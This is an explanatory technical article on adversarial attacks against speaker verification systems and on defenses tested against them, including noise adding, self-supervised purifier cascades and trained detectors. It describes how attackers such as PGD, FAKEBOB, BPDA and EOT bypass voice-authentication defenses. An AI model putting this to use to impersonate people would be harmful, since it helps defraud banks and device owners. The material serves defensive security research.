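# Defenses of speaker verification systems against adversarial perturbations

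## How speaker verification works, how it is attacked and how defenses are tested

Speaker verification is the task of deciding from a recording whether a speaker is who they claim to be. A verifier compares the recording with a single enrolled voice and accepts or rejects the recording. This is a narrower task than speaker identification, which picks one person out of an enrolled group. Banks use speaker verification to authorize transactions, makers of phones and smart speakers use it to control access to devices, and forensic examiners use it to compare voices.

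An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the audio, computed to make a speaker verification system decide wrongly. A listener still hears the original speaker, but the verifier accepts an impostor or rejects the rightful user. Researchers have proposed many defenses since about 2019. *The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into three families: model enhancement, which mostly means training the verifier on attacked examples; purification, which processes every input before scoring to remove or disrupt a possible perturbation; and detection, which aims to recognize and discard attacked recordings. How well a defense appears to work depends heavily on which attacker its designers tested it against.

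### From waveform to decision

A trial is one comparison of a test recording with an enrolled speaker. It is a target trial if the recording is of that speaker and a non-target trial if it is of someone else.

In a trial with four seconds of test speech, sampled 16,000 times per second, the recording is a list of 64,000 numbers. Raw samples describe a voice poorly, so the first stage cuts the list into short overlapping frames, typically one every hundredth of a second, and measures the energy of each frame in a set of frequency bands. With 80 bands, a common choice, this gives a table of about 400 rows and 80 columns, called the log filterbank features. Other systems use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a more compact description of the same spectrum. Many systems then normalize the features to reduce channel and room effects, and drop frames without speech, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues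 (2022) describe in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*.

A neural network turns the table into a speaker embedding, a fixed-length vector that represents the speaker. The x-vector is an influential early kind, and many later designs keep its layout. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks…* (2021) divides the network into three parts. An encoder computes a representation of each frame, a pooling layer merges the frames of a recording of any length into one vector, and a classification head assigns that vector to one of the speakers in the training data. The classification is used only in training, since customers who enroll later are not among those speakers. Engineers take the embedding from the head's first hidden layer instead. ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used network with 6.4 million parameters, produces embeddings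 of 512 numbers. The i-vector, which comes from a statistical mixture model of speech, was the standard before neural embeddings became common, and several early attacks targeted i-vector systems.

The verifier now compares the test embedding with the one it stored at enrollment. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{e_{\text{test}} \cdot e_{\text{enroll}}}{\|e_{\text{test}}\| \, \|e_{\text{enroll}}\|}$$

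The cosine similarity score lies between −1 and 1. Some systems instead use probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), a scoring model that needs its own training data. Either way, the system accepts the claimed identity if the score reaches a threshold θ, which the operator sets in advance using trials with known answers.

A verifier gives a high score to speech that resembles the enrolled voice, which can include a recording of that voice replayed through a loudspeaker or good synthetic speech. Many systems therefore also run a countermeasure, a separate model that classifies speech as genuine or as replayed, synthesized or converted from another person's voice. A claim usually has to pass both. *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification* (Das, Tian and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes these older forms of spoofing from adversarial attacks by what is optimized.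 Developers of speech synthesis try to make speech sound natural and resemble a speaker, and the ability to fool verifiers is a by-product. An adversarial attacker optimizes the audio directly against the output of the attacked system or a similar one. The attacker can start with the impostor's own natural speech, which may not contain the traces of synthesis that a countermeasure learns to detect. Countermeasures are also vulnerable to perturbations, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) note in *Black-Box Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures Using Transferability of Adversarial Examples*.

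### The perturbation as an optimization problem

An attacker starts from a recording x and looks for an addition δ that moves the score as far as possible within a size limit ε:

$$\max_{\delta} \; J(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

J is the score s against the victim's enrolled voice when the attacker wants to impersonate the victim, and −s when the attacker wants to lock out a rightful user. The norm determines how the perturbation's size is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single sample may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit is on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker may concentrate much of the change in a few stretches of the recording.

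In a neural verifier, every stage from the waveform to the cosine score is normally differentiable. Someone who holds the model's parameters can therefore compute by backpropagation how much each of the 64,000 samples raises or lowers the score. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this gradient once and shifts every sample by the same amount in the helpful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, write the ℓ∞ version as

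$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k))\big)$$

where α is the step size and the projection Π pulls back any sample that has strayed more than ε from its original value. For the ℓ2 norm, the gradient divided by its own length replaces the sign. MI-FGSM, a variant with momentum, steps along a running total of past gradients:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_k)\|_1}$$

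It then applies the same update with the sign of $g_{k+1}$. The factor μ controls how much of the earlier direction the update retains. Retaining some of it makes the search less likely to oscillate between conflicting gradients.

Papers usually report the size of the result as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), with the perturbation as the noise:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_x}{P_\delta}$$

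At 30 dB, the speech has 1,000 times the power of the perturbation. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the speech has √1000, or about 32, times the amplitude of the perturbation. In 16-bit audio, where samples range from −32,768 to 32,767, speech with a typical amplitude of 1,000 would carry a perturbation of about 32. At 60 dB, the perturbation would shrink to 1, the smallest step the format can represent.

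SNR is only a rough guide to what people hear because it averages over the whole recording, while a perturbation of constant strength is most audible in the pauses, where no speech covers it. In *Who is Real Bob?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked listeners to compare original and attacked recordings and found that they had difficulty telling the speakers apart. This result concerns only the speaker's identity, so a listener could agree that the speaker is the same and still notice a faint hiss.

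### Attacks without the model's parameters

PGD and MI-FGSM are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker can read the model's parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, or develop attacks on substitute models.

FAKEBOB, an attack that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the gradient with an estimate from repeated queries. The attacker makes a batch of copies of the current recording, adds different random noise to each, and submits them all. Noise that raises the score indicates a useful direction, and an average of the noises weighted by their scores approximates the gradient. The attacker then takes a signed step, clips the total change to the permitted size, and repeats the process with a new batch. Later tests used batches of 50 and a limit of 200 rounds, so an attack could take up to about 10,000 queries.

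Such an attacker also does not know the threshold θ. Raising a score from 0.1 to 0.3 does not get a recording accepted if the threshold is 0.4. FAKEBOB therefore estimates θ and uses the estimate in its objective. Chen and colleagues reported success in 99% of targeted attempts against three types of open-source recognizer, including an x-vector system.

Some systems return only a decision, not a score. An attacker can still use a transfer attack, which involves training or downloading a substitute model, computing a perturbation against it with white-box methods, and submitting the recording to the real system. The attack works to the extent that the two models respond to the same features of a voice. In the 2019 FAKEBOB study, transferred recordings succeeded in 34 to 68% of attempts, except against one commercial verification service. Stronger perturbations transferred more often but were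 also louder.

### Reading an equal error rate

Most papers on speaker verification summarize accuracy in one number, the equal error rate (EER). Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections, and the EER is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. A verifier whose scores had nothing to do with the speaker would have an EER of 50%, so the figures of 70 or 80% common in papers on attacks can look like mistakes.

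An invented example shows how they arise, using five target trials, five non-target trials and a threshold that the operator has fixed at 0.40.

| Situation | Target scores | Non-target scores | EER | False acceptances at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.00, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0% | 0% |
| Strong attack on all trials | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70 | 80% | 80% |
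| Mild attack on impostors only | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.42, 0.44, 0.46, 0.48, 0.50 | 0% | 100% |

The strong attack lowers rightful users' scores and raises impostors' scores until most impostors score higher than most rightful users. At a threshold of 0.40, the system rejects four of the five rightful users and accepts four of the five impostors. No other threshold gives equal error rates below this level, so the EER is 80%. An EER above 50% thus means that the scores still separate the two groups, but in the wrong order. Attacking only the impostors' recordings can have the same effect if it raises their scores enough, because a perturbed recording can match the victim's enrolled voice better than the victim's own speech from another day.

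In the mild attack, every impostor gets in, yet the EER is zero because the calculation moves the threshold to just above 0.50, where the groups separate perfectly. A deployed system keeps the threshold its operator chose before the attack, so a bank needs to know the false acceptance rate at that threshold. Chen and colleagues observed in 2022 that the FAKEBOB attack likewise leaves its recordings close to the decision boundary, because it stops as soon as it succeeds. Recalculating the threshold could therefore hide much of such an attack's success. The EER can also hide false rejections. If a defense lowers all scores equally, the EER stays the same, but the system rejects more genuine customers at the old threshold.

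*Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) attacks only 500 target and 500 non-target trials, drawn at random from a standard list of 37,720, because computing the perturbations takes a lot of computation. An EER over such a set combines two kinds of attack. Impersonation, tested on the non-target trials, needs only the attacker's own recording. Forcing a false rejection, tested on the target trials, requires control over the channel so that the attacker can alter the rightful user's speech on its way to the system.

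### How vulnerable undefended verifiers are

Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) were among the first to attack a neural verifier with perturbations. They tested one white-box and two black-box attacks on an end-to-end network, using two older speech collections, YOHO and NTIMIT. According to the overview by Das and colleagues, the white-box attack cut accuracy from 87.5% to 25.75%. *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems* (2019) extended the finding to i-vector systems, statistical systems then in wide use, and showed that perturbations computed against an i-vector system also affect x-vector systems.

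*x-Vectors Meet Adversarial Attacks* (Villalba, Zhang and Dehak, 2020) was the first benchmark of strong x-vector verifiers under attack. It tested three architectures that had ranked among the best in recent evaluations, using FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses optimization to search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. All three were highly vulnerable to a white-box attacker, even at an SNR of 30 to 60 dB. Perturbations made with smaller networks also worked against a larger one that the attacker could not inspect, so keeping a model secret did not fully protect it.

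Verifiers have become much more accurate since, without becoming safe. Bai and colleagues tested four current networks in 2026 on 4,000 trials from VoxCeleb1, a collection of speech from YouTube videos. On unattacked speech the EERs were 1.25% for ECAPA-TDNN, 0.85% for CAM++, 0.70% for a 221-layer ResNet and 0.20% for SimAMResNet. After 200 steps of a white-box attack, they stood at about 80% in most cases, with an average SNR above 30 dB throughout. For ECAPA-TDNN the EER rose with the number of steps as follows:

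| Attack on undefended ECAPA-TDNN | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 26.70% | 69.35% | 81.20% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 33.75% | 75.75% | 81.50% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 27.90% | 70.60% | 80.60% |

The step settings explain part of the rise in EER with more steps. For MI-FGSM and ℓ∞ PGD, the researchers allowed each sample to change by up to 30 units but moved it by only one unit per step. A 10-step run can therefore use at most a third of the allowance, and its lower EER partly reflects a quieter perturbation. Runs of 50 and 200 steps can both reach the limit, so the gain between them comes from a better search. A defense that holds against 10 steps has therefore withstood a fairly weak attack.

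FAKEBOB, which had no access to the parameters, succeeded in 76.60% of attempts at a fixed threshold. Its recordings had an average SNR of 24.95 dB, so the perturbation was nearly 6% of the amplitude of the speech, about twice the proportion at 30 dB. An attacker without the parameters therefore loses some stealth but keeps much of the attack's effectiveness. *SVeritas* (2025), a general benchmark suite for speaker verification, includes adversarial attacks among its stress conditions, along with noise, reverberation, audio codecs and the speaker's age.

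### What the attacker knows about the defense

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe how much an attacker knows about the verifier. The attacker's knowledge of the defense can vary independently. An attacker might have every parameter of the verifier but not know that a filter is applied to its input, or might see only the verifier's scores but know exactly which filter is used.

At the lowest level, the attacker knows nothing about the defense. The tester computes perturbations against the undefended verifier, then switches the defense on and measures how many attacks still succeed. This non-adaptive attack takes little work, because one set of attacked recordings can be used to test any number of defenses. A good result shows that the defense disrupts perturbations made for the undefended system. That has some practical value, for instance against someone who prepared the recordings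 before the operator installed the defense, or who practiced on an undefended substitute. But a perturbation fitted closely to one model may be fragile, and simple noise or compression may spoil it without making the system any harder to attack with new perturbations. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, a survey by Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks the minimum requirement for a feasible defense. Failure at this level is more informative than success, since an attacker who knew more would do at least as well.

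The non-adaptive test is somewhat artificial for query attacks, because anyone who queries a live system receives scores that already reflect its defense, whether or not they know about it. In the 2022 study by Chen and colleagues, queries go through the defense in the adaptive version of FAKEBOB and bypass it in the non-adaptive version.

Partial knowledge covers a wide range of cases. For example, an attacker may know the type of a purifier but not its parameters, and train a similar one as a stand-in. If the defense withstands this attack, the test shows that secrecy helps, but only while the parameters stay secret. Relying on secret random numbers is easier to justify, because the operator can draw new ones for every recording. A test can therefore reasonably assume that the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*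 (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), a study of image classifiers that shaped later testing practice, makes this assumption and otherwise gives the attacker full knowledge of the system.

With full knowledge, the attacker can mount an adaptive attack, computed against the whole system with the defense included. Let g be the processing that the defense applies to its input. The attacker now solves

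$$\max_{\delta} \; s\big(g(x+\delta),\, x_{\text{enroll}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The limit still applies to the recording that the attacker submits, but the perturbation must now be effective after g has processed it. If g is a low-pass filter, for example, the gradient through g steers the perturbation away from the frequencies that the filter removes, and PGD needs no modification.

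The white-box adaptive test is useful as a worst case because it separates defenses that make attacks difficult from those that work only when the attacker doesn't expect them. Real criminals may never have the knowledge this test assumes. Das and colleagues raise this doubt and suggest that black-box attacks may be more realistic, since a person with full access to a system might not need to fake a voice.

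### Attacking through steps without a usable gradient

Many defenses contain a step that leaves the attacker without a usable gradient. A simple example is quantization, which rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of a fixed number. With multiples of 0.005, a sample of 0.0137 becomes 0.015, and it still does if the attacker raises it to 0.0138. The derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient doesn't show PGD which way to change the sample, even though larger changes would affect the score.

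Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from the 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues, gets around this. The attacker runs the real defense in the forward direction, so that the score is correct, and replaces it with a similar differentiable function ĝ only when computing the gradient. Purifiers try to leave ordinary speech almost unchanged, g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest replacement is therefore the identity function, whose derivative is 1. Writing f for the undefended model's score, the approximation at a recording x̂ is

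$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In the example, the attacker calculates how the score changes with the rounded value 0.015 and uses the result to adjust the original value, 0.0137. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but over many steps the errors tend to matter little. In experiments by Athalye and colleagues, using the approximation in the forward direction as well made the attack far weaker or useless, because the attacker was then optimizing against a different defense from the one deployed.

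A defense that adds random noise poses another problem. The gradient for one draw of the noise may point in a direction that fails on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) has the attacker maximize the average score over the draws r, and estimates the gradient from R of them:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[f(g_r(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x f(g_r(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \nabla_x f(g_{r_i}(x))$$

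The averaging produces a perturbation that works on most draws, including the one that the operator will make later. It also requires more computation. With R = 50 draws per step, a 100-step attack needs 5,000 gradients instead of 100. A test with a small R may therefore make a randomized defense look stronger than it would be against an attacker who uses more computation. If the processing is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker combines the two techniques.

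Defenses that run a network many times in succession, as some generative purifiers do, can also make gradients vanish or explode during backpropagation. Athalye and colleagues handle such cases with a change of variables that restricts the attacker's search to inputs the purifier would leave unchanged, so the gradient no longer has to pass through the purifier.

Results in image classification are a reason for caution about any claim of robustness. Nine defenses at a 2018 conference claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them relied on making gradients unusable, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more defenses, although the designers had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy broke all thirteen. The researchers concluded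 that adaptive attacks are hard to automate and need careful tuning to each defense, so a paper's use of an "adaptive attack" does not by itself guarantee that the defense was tested well.

Test results can suggest that the attack used against a defense was too weak. An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step, and a white-box attack more often than a black-box one. Success should rise with the size limit on the perturbation and reach 100% when the limit is removed. Random guessing should not find perturbations that a gradient-based search missed. If the results violate these expectations, the search has probably got stuck. Passing all these checks does not prove that the defense is secure, because that would require ruling out every possible method of attack.

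Chen and colleagues attacked speech codecs in a speaker identification task, using BPDA with the identity function as the approximation. The attack defeated MP3 and AAC compression at a variable bit rate but failed against five codecs at a constant bit rate. They found that constant-bit-rate compression alters the waveform too much for the identity function to approximate it, and that the attack would need a better approximation. The accuracy that remained under attack therefore reflected the poor approximation at least as much as the strength of the codecs.

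## Purifiers tested against attacks that ignore them

Purification appeals to operators because they can add it to an existing system without changing the verifier. In their 2023 overview, Wu and colleagues sort purifiers into five kinds: discarding detail by lossy processing, smoothing with filters, estimating and removing the perturbation, adding noise, and regenerating the speech with a generative model. In 2021, one research group tried adding noise and another tried regeneration, and both reported large gains, mostly against attackers who had not accounted for the defense.

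### Adding noise to the input

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2021), Chang, Chen and colleagues sought a defense against FAKEBOB that was lightweight enough for smart-home devices. They noticed that FAKEBOB's perturbations look like white noise, spread evenly over the spectrum, and tried both removing noise and adding it. Their denoising function generates Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, compares its spectrum with that of the recording, and removes what resembles the noise. Their noise-adding function adds a separate random number to each audio sample.

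They tested both on an i-vector system and on a Gaussian mixture model (GMM) system, an older statistical design that scores how well the features of a recording fit a model of the enrolled speaker. Neither is a neural verifier. Two speakers from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, served in turn as the enrolled user, and FAKEBOB attacked each with 20 recordings from four impostors. It could change each sample by up to 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about 66 units in 16-bit audio. Since both defenses involve random draws, the researchers ran recordings through the system 100 times and averaged the results. For the GMM system with σ = 0.002, the averages over the two users were:

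| Defense | FAKEBOB success | Rounds per attack | Time per attack | EER without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23 | 159 s | 1.0% |
| Denoising | 56% | 23 | 236 s | 2.9% |
| Added noise | 5.2% | 605 | 3,993 s | 1.9% |

On the i-vector system, which was tested with one of the two users, denoising reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 40.5%, and adding noise reduced it to 1.0%.

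Added noise was thus the better defense, and it was also faster. Processing 200 clips on the GMM system took about 18 seconds with no defense, about 19 with noise, and 31 with denoising. Noise affected genuine users unevenly, raising the EER from 0.97% to 1.26% for one enrolled speaker and from 1.12% to 2.58% for the other. It also shifts the scores, so an operator who added it would have to reset the threshold. For the first speaker, the threshold at which the two error rates are equal dropped from 0.1285 to 0.0810.

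Added noise can weaken a perturbation's effect because verifiers work with the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band. For example, in a quiet band where the speech has an energy of 1, a perturbation that adds 10 raises the logarithm by ln(11), or 2.4. If the defense adds noise with an energy of 10, the same perturbation raises the total only from 11 to 21, and the logarithm by 0.65. Noise with σ = 0.002 has at least as much power as any perturbation that stays within ±0.002, so it can mask much of the perturbation's effect wherever the speech is quiet.

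FAKEBOB sent its queries to the defended system, so this was not quite a test against an attack that ignores the defense. The defense's noise also disturbed the search. In its original settings, FAKEBOB probes the verifier with noise of standard deviation 0.001. The defense's noise was twice as strong, so much of the difference between two returned scores would have come from the defense rather than the probe. FAKEBOB also stops at its first success, which may be due more to a lucky draw of the defense's noise than to a good perturbation, and the same recording can then fail when the noise is drawn again. The denoising result fits this explanation, since the attack needed no more rounds than before but its recordings failed almost half the time afterwards.

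A random defense also gives the attacker a new chance of success with every attempt. If each recording had the average 5.2% chance of acceptance, ten submissions would succeed at least once about 41% of the time. The noise is therefore more useful in a system that locks an account after a few failures.

### Why small changes undo a perturbation

FAKEBOB has a parameter κ that sets how far above the threshold the attack must push the score. In 2019, Chen and colleagues normally left it at zero, so the recordings ended up close to the threshold. One of their GMM systems had a threshold of 0.091. Suppose an impostor's natural recording scores 0.020 on that system and the finished attack scores 0.093. The perturbation has raised the score by 0.073, to 0.002 above the threshold. Processing that removes 5% of this gain lowers the score to about 0.089, and the system rejects the recording. Over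 many such recordings, the measured success rate would fall from 100% to zero, although 95% of the perturbation's effect remained.

An attacker who continues until the score reaches 0.118, about 30% above the threshold, has a much larger margin. To stop the attack, the processing would have to remove more than a quarter of the gain in score. The attacker only has to suspect that there is some processing, without knowing what it is.

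The team behind the noise defense tested exactly this in an extended version of their paper, *Defending against FakeBob Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems with Noise-Adding* (2022). They computed the perturbations on the undefended GMM system and submitted them to the defended one, this time with five enrolled users. They call this an adaptive attack because the attacker chooses to bypass the noise, but the basic version is what other researchers would call non-adaptive. With σ = 0.002, the results were:

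| How the attacker computed the perturbation | Largest change per sample | Success against added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Without the noise | 0.001 | 14.17% |
| Without the noise | 0.002 | 33.45% |
| Without the noise, aiming 10% above the threshold | 0.002 | 39.40% |
| Without the noise, aiming 30% above the threshold | 0.002 | 49.81% |
| Without the noise, louder perturbation | 0.005 | 72.72% |

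Without any defense, about 90% of the attacks limited to 0.002 succeeded. The attacker did far better by avoiding the noise during the search than by querying through it, although the earlier 5.2% comes from the 2021 experiment, which had a different set of users, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Aiming 30% above the threshold raised success by another 16 percentage points and lengthened the total computation from 31 to 45 hours. Increasing the noise to σ = 0.005 lowered the success rate of attacks limited to 0.002 to about 21%, whatever their margin. But it also raised the EER on genuine speech to 11.57%, compared with 6.20% without noise and 7.14% with σ = 0.002 for these five users.

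The researchers left out expectation over transformation (EOT), arguing that FAKEBOB already averages over noisy copies of the recording. This argument is only partly convincing, because FAKEBOB has to use the same 50 queries per round to average out the defense's noise and estimate the gradient, and an attacker could send more. Chen and colleagues went further in 2022 with adaptive attacks on 22 input transformations.

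Gradient attacks with a fixed number of steps usually push the score as far as the size limit allows, but even they can fail when the input changes, so a thin margin is not the only reason for failure. For example, an attacker may add up to ten units of perturbation to a recording that scores 0.30, where the threshold is 0.50. Each unit raises the score by 0.030 if it goes into frequencies above 4 kHz and by 0.025 if it goes below. An attacker who doesn't know of any defense puts all ten units above 4 kHz and reaches 0.60. A filter that removes those frequencies returns the score to 0.30, and the defense looks perfect. An attacker who knows about the filter puts all ten units below 4 kHz and passes the threshold with 0.55. The first test measured how poorly a perturbation made for the unfiltered system works on the filtered one, whereas the filter lowered the score an informed attacker can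 reach by only 0.05.

### Rebuilding speech with self-supervised models

A self-supervised model learns from recordings without labels, because the correct answer is part of the recording. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) used TERA, a model that learns to repair damaged speech features, in *Adversarial Defense for Automatic Speaker Verification by Cascaded Self-Supervised Learning Models*. The same team developed the idea more fully in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning*, where they varied the kinds of damage.

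Training starts with the features X of a clean recording, in this case 24 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients for every frame. A function M damages them, and the model R has to restore the original:

$$\min_R \; \big\| R(M(X)) - X \big\|_1$$

The best version combined three kinds of damage:

- Time masking selects 15% of the frames in blocks of seven, or about 70 milliseconds, roughly the length of a speech sound. It usually sets them to zero, sometimes swaps in frames from elsewhere and sometimes leaves them unchanged.
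- Channel masking sets five neighboring coefficients to zero throughout the recording. In one case out of six it masks nothing.
- Magnitude alteration adds Gaussian noise to all the features of a recording, with a probability of 15%.

The unchanged cases prepare the model for later use, when it will receive whole recordings. The team trained the model, a small one with three transformer layers, on 2,442 hours of speech from 6,112 speakers, without any adversarial examples. The researchers considered this an advantage over earlier defenses that had to learn from attacked recordings and tended to fit the particular attack used in training.

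The model has to use the surrounding speech to fill a gap, so it learns which features normally occur together. An adversarial perturbation follows the gradient of the verifier's score and is mostly unrelated to what could be predicted from the neighboring frames. A model that outputs typical speech should therefore reproduce the voice and remove much of the perturbation. However, nothing is masked when the verifier is in use, which weakens this argument. The model receives the perturbation along with the speech, and copying the input is often a good way to reconstruct frames that look intact. One pass will probably remove only part of the perturbation.

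The researchers accordingly chained several identical copies, each working on the output of the one before. The verifier in their first paper was an r-vector system, which computes its embedding with a ResNet. They attacked 1,000 trials from VoxCeleb1 with five steps of the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of ℓ∞ PGD. As they added models, the EER on attacked trials fell and the EER on genuine trials rose. They compared a chain of ten with three simple smoothing filters:

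| Processing before the r-vector system | EER, genuine trials | EER, attacked trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.87% | 66.02% |
| Ten self-supervised models | 17.32% | 22.94% |
| Median filter | 27.06% | 29.65% |
| Mean filter | 27.71% | 29.44% |
| Gaussian filter | 30.30% | 31.60% |

The filters removed nearly all of the attack's effect, since the two columns differ by less than three points, but they also removed much of what distinguishes one speaker from another. The chain of models kept more of the voice, but its error was already 17.32% on genuine trials, without any attack, and this accounts for most of its error under attack.

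The genuine EER depended on the type of damage used in training. A single model trained only with channel masking raised it from 8.87% to 22.59%, and a second copy raised it to 29.50%. Models also trained with time masking learned to use context and distorted the speech less. Nine copies of the model trained with all three types of damage gave a genuine EER of 14.59%. Retraining the verifier for three epochs on a mixture of original and reconstructed speech lowered this to 11.99% with no loss of protection. For an x-vector system, nine models raised the genuine EER from 6.59% to 11.29%, and similar retraining lowered it to 8.29%.

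These verifiers date from 2021 and were not especially accurate. A purifier that added two percentage points to the EER of any network Bai and colleagues tested in 2026 would more than double that network's error on ordinary speech.

### Measures for comparing purifiers

Before 2021, researchers had no common way to report how well such a defense worked. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning* proposed a set of measures that all use one threshold. The tester sets it at the equal error rate (EER) point on genuine trials and keeps it for the attacked trials, as an operator would.

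| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| GenEER | Equal error rate on genuine trials, with the purifier running |
| AdvFAR | Share of attacked impostor recordings that the system accepts |
| AdvFRR | Share of attacked recordings of the rightful user that the system rejects |
| j-FAR | False acceptances over genuine and attacked non-target trials together |
| j-FRR | False rejections over genuine and attacked target trials together |

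With nine models in front of the r-vector system, AdvFAR fell from 72.30% to 20.82% and AdvFRR from 64.29% to 22.72%. For the x-vector system, AdvFAR fell from 67.29% to 26.21% and AdvFRR from 82.25% to 27.06%. The r-vector system's AdvFAR dropped similarly under two other attacks, one that takes a single gradient step and one that alters a single feature value at a time.

Both AdvFAR and AdvFRR need to be reported, because the worst purifier would have ranked first on impostor acceptances alone. This purifier, a copy of the model trained only with channel masking, cut the x-vector system's AdvFAR to 7.43%, the lowest figure for that system. But the system's AdvFRR was still 61.90%, and its GenEER had nearly tripled to 19.50%.

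The joint measures depend on how common attacks are. If there are r genuine trials for every attacked one, the joint false rejection rate is

$$\text{j-FRR} = \frac{r \cdot \text{GenFRR} + \text{AdvFRR}}{r+1}$$

where GenFRR is the false rejection rate on genuine trials, equal to GenEER at the chosen threshold. With equal numbers (r = 1), the nine models halve the r-vector system's rate, from about 37% to 19%. As attacks become rarer, the damage to genuine speech counts for more. The researchers found that the undefended system had the lower joint false rejection rate once genuine trials outnumbered attacked ones by about eight to one. For the simple filters, the point came at two to one.

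A bank that receives one attack in every 10,000 calls would be far beyond both. It might still want the purifier, because a false acceptance can cost it much more than a repeated call. The joint rates do not include such costs. The team defined corresponding measures for detectors, including the team's own detector, which checks for unusual changes in scores under purification.

### What the attackers of the cascade knew

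In the main experiments, the attacker knew every parameter of the verifier and had the victim's enrollment recording but did not know that any purifier existed. Wu and colleagues considered this the most realistic case, since someone who queries a system from outside is unlikely to learn everything about it. But by the same reasoning, such an attacker would also be unlikely to know the verifier's parameters.

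The attack's strength is hard to judge. It altered the table of features directly instead of the waveform, which gave the simulated attacker extra freedom, because a real attacker has to submit audio and some changes to the features may not correspond to any waveform. But the attack ran for only five steps, half as many as the weakest attacks that Bai and colleagues ran.

Both papers also include attackers with some knowledge of the purifier. In the first, the attacker trains a substitute purifier with the same recipe but a different random seed and computes the perturbation through one copy of it. Under this attack, the undefended r-vector system had an EER of 54.55%. One real purifier, the number the attacker had planned for, lowered this only to 53.68%, while two lowered it to 47.62% and three to 40.69%.

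In the second paper, the strongest attacker had the purifier's parameters but again computed the perturbation through a single copy, while the defender used nine. The joint false acceptance rate, measured on equal numbers of unattacked and attacked trials, was 23.14%, compared with 17.75% for the uninformed attacker. Since the rate for unattacked impostors was 14.59% in both cases, the rate for attacked recordings must have risen from about 21% to 32%.

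The cascade's designers showed that it withstands attackers who underestimate its length, but neither paper reports an attack computed through the full chain. The designers argued that such an attack takes so much memory and computation that a long enough chain could be a good defense. But nine three-layer models have 27 transformer layers in total, all of them differentiable, and Bai and colleagues ran 200-step attacks on a verifier with 221 layers. An attacker short of memory could also try backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), replacing the chain with the identity function when computing gradients.

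## Detectors tested on familiar, unfamiliar and adaptive attacks

A purifier alters every recording, including those of rightful users, so it reduces accuracy somewhat even when nobody is attacking. A detector rejects recordings it judges to be attacked, and the verifier scores the rest unaltered. The detector therefore affects rightful users only when it rejects a genuine recording by mistake (a false alarm). Some detectors are neural networks trained on attacked speech. Others alter the recording slightly and measure how much the verification score changes, so they need no attacked speech for training.

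### Networks trained on attacked speech

Li, Li and colleagues (2020) made what they describe as the first attempt to protect a verifier with a separate detection network in *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification*. The network resembles VGG, an older design for recognizing images. It takes the same input as the verifiers, a table of 24 cepstral coefficients per frame. Four convolutional layers detect local patterns in the table, a pooling layer summarizes them over the whole recording, and the last layers classify the recording as genuine or attacked.

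The researchers made one attacked version of each of about 4,500 VoxCeleb1 recordings, then trained the network on 30 speakers and tested it on 10 others. They used two attack methods that alter the features directly. At each step, BIM, the close relative of PGD, changes all the values a little, while the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) changes only the value with the most influence on the score.

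| Attacks in training | Attacks in the test | Accuracy | Detection EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM on x-vector system | The same | 99.83% | 0.18% |
| BIM on i-vector system | BIM on r-vector system | 72.45% | 6.27% |
| JSMA on x-vector system | BIM on x-vector system | 57.73% | 10.15% |
| BIM on x-vector system | JSMA on x-vector system | 48.61% | 50.55% |
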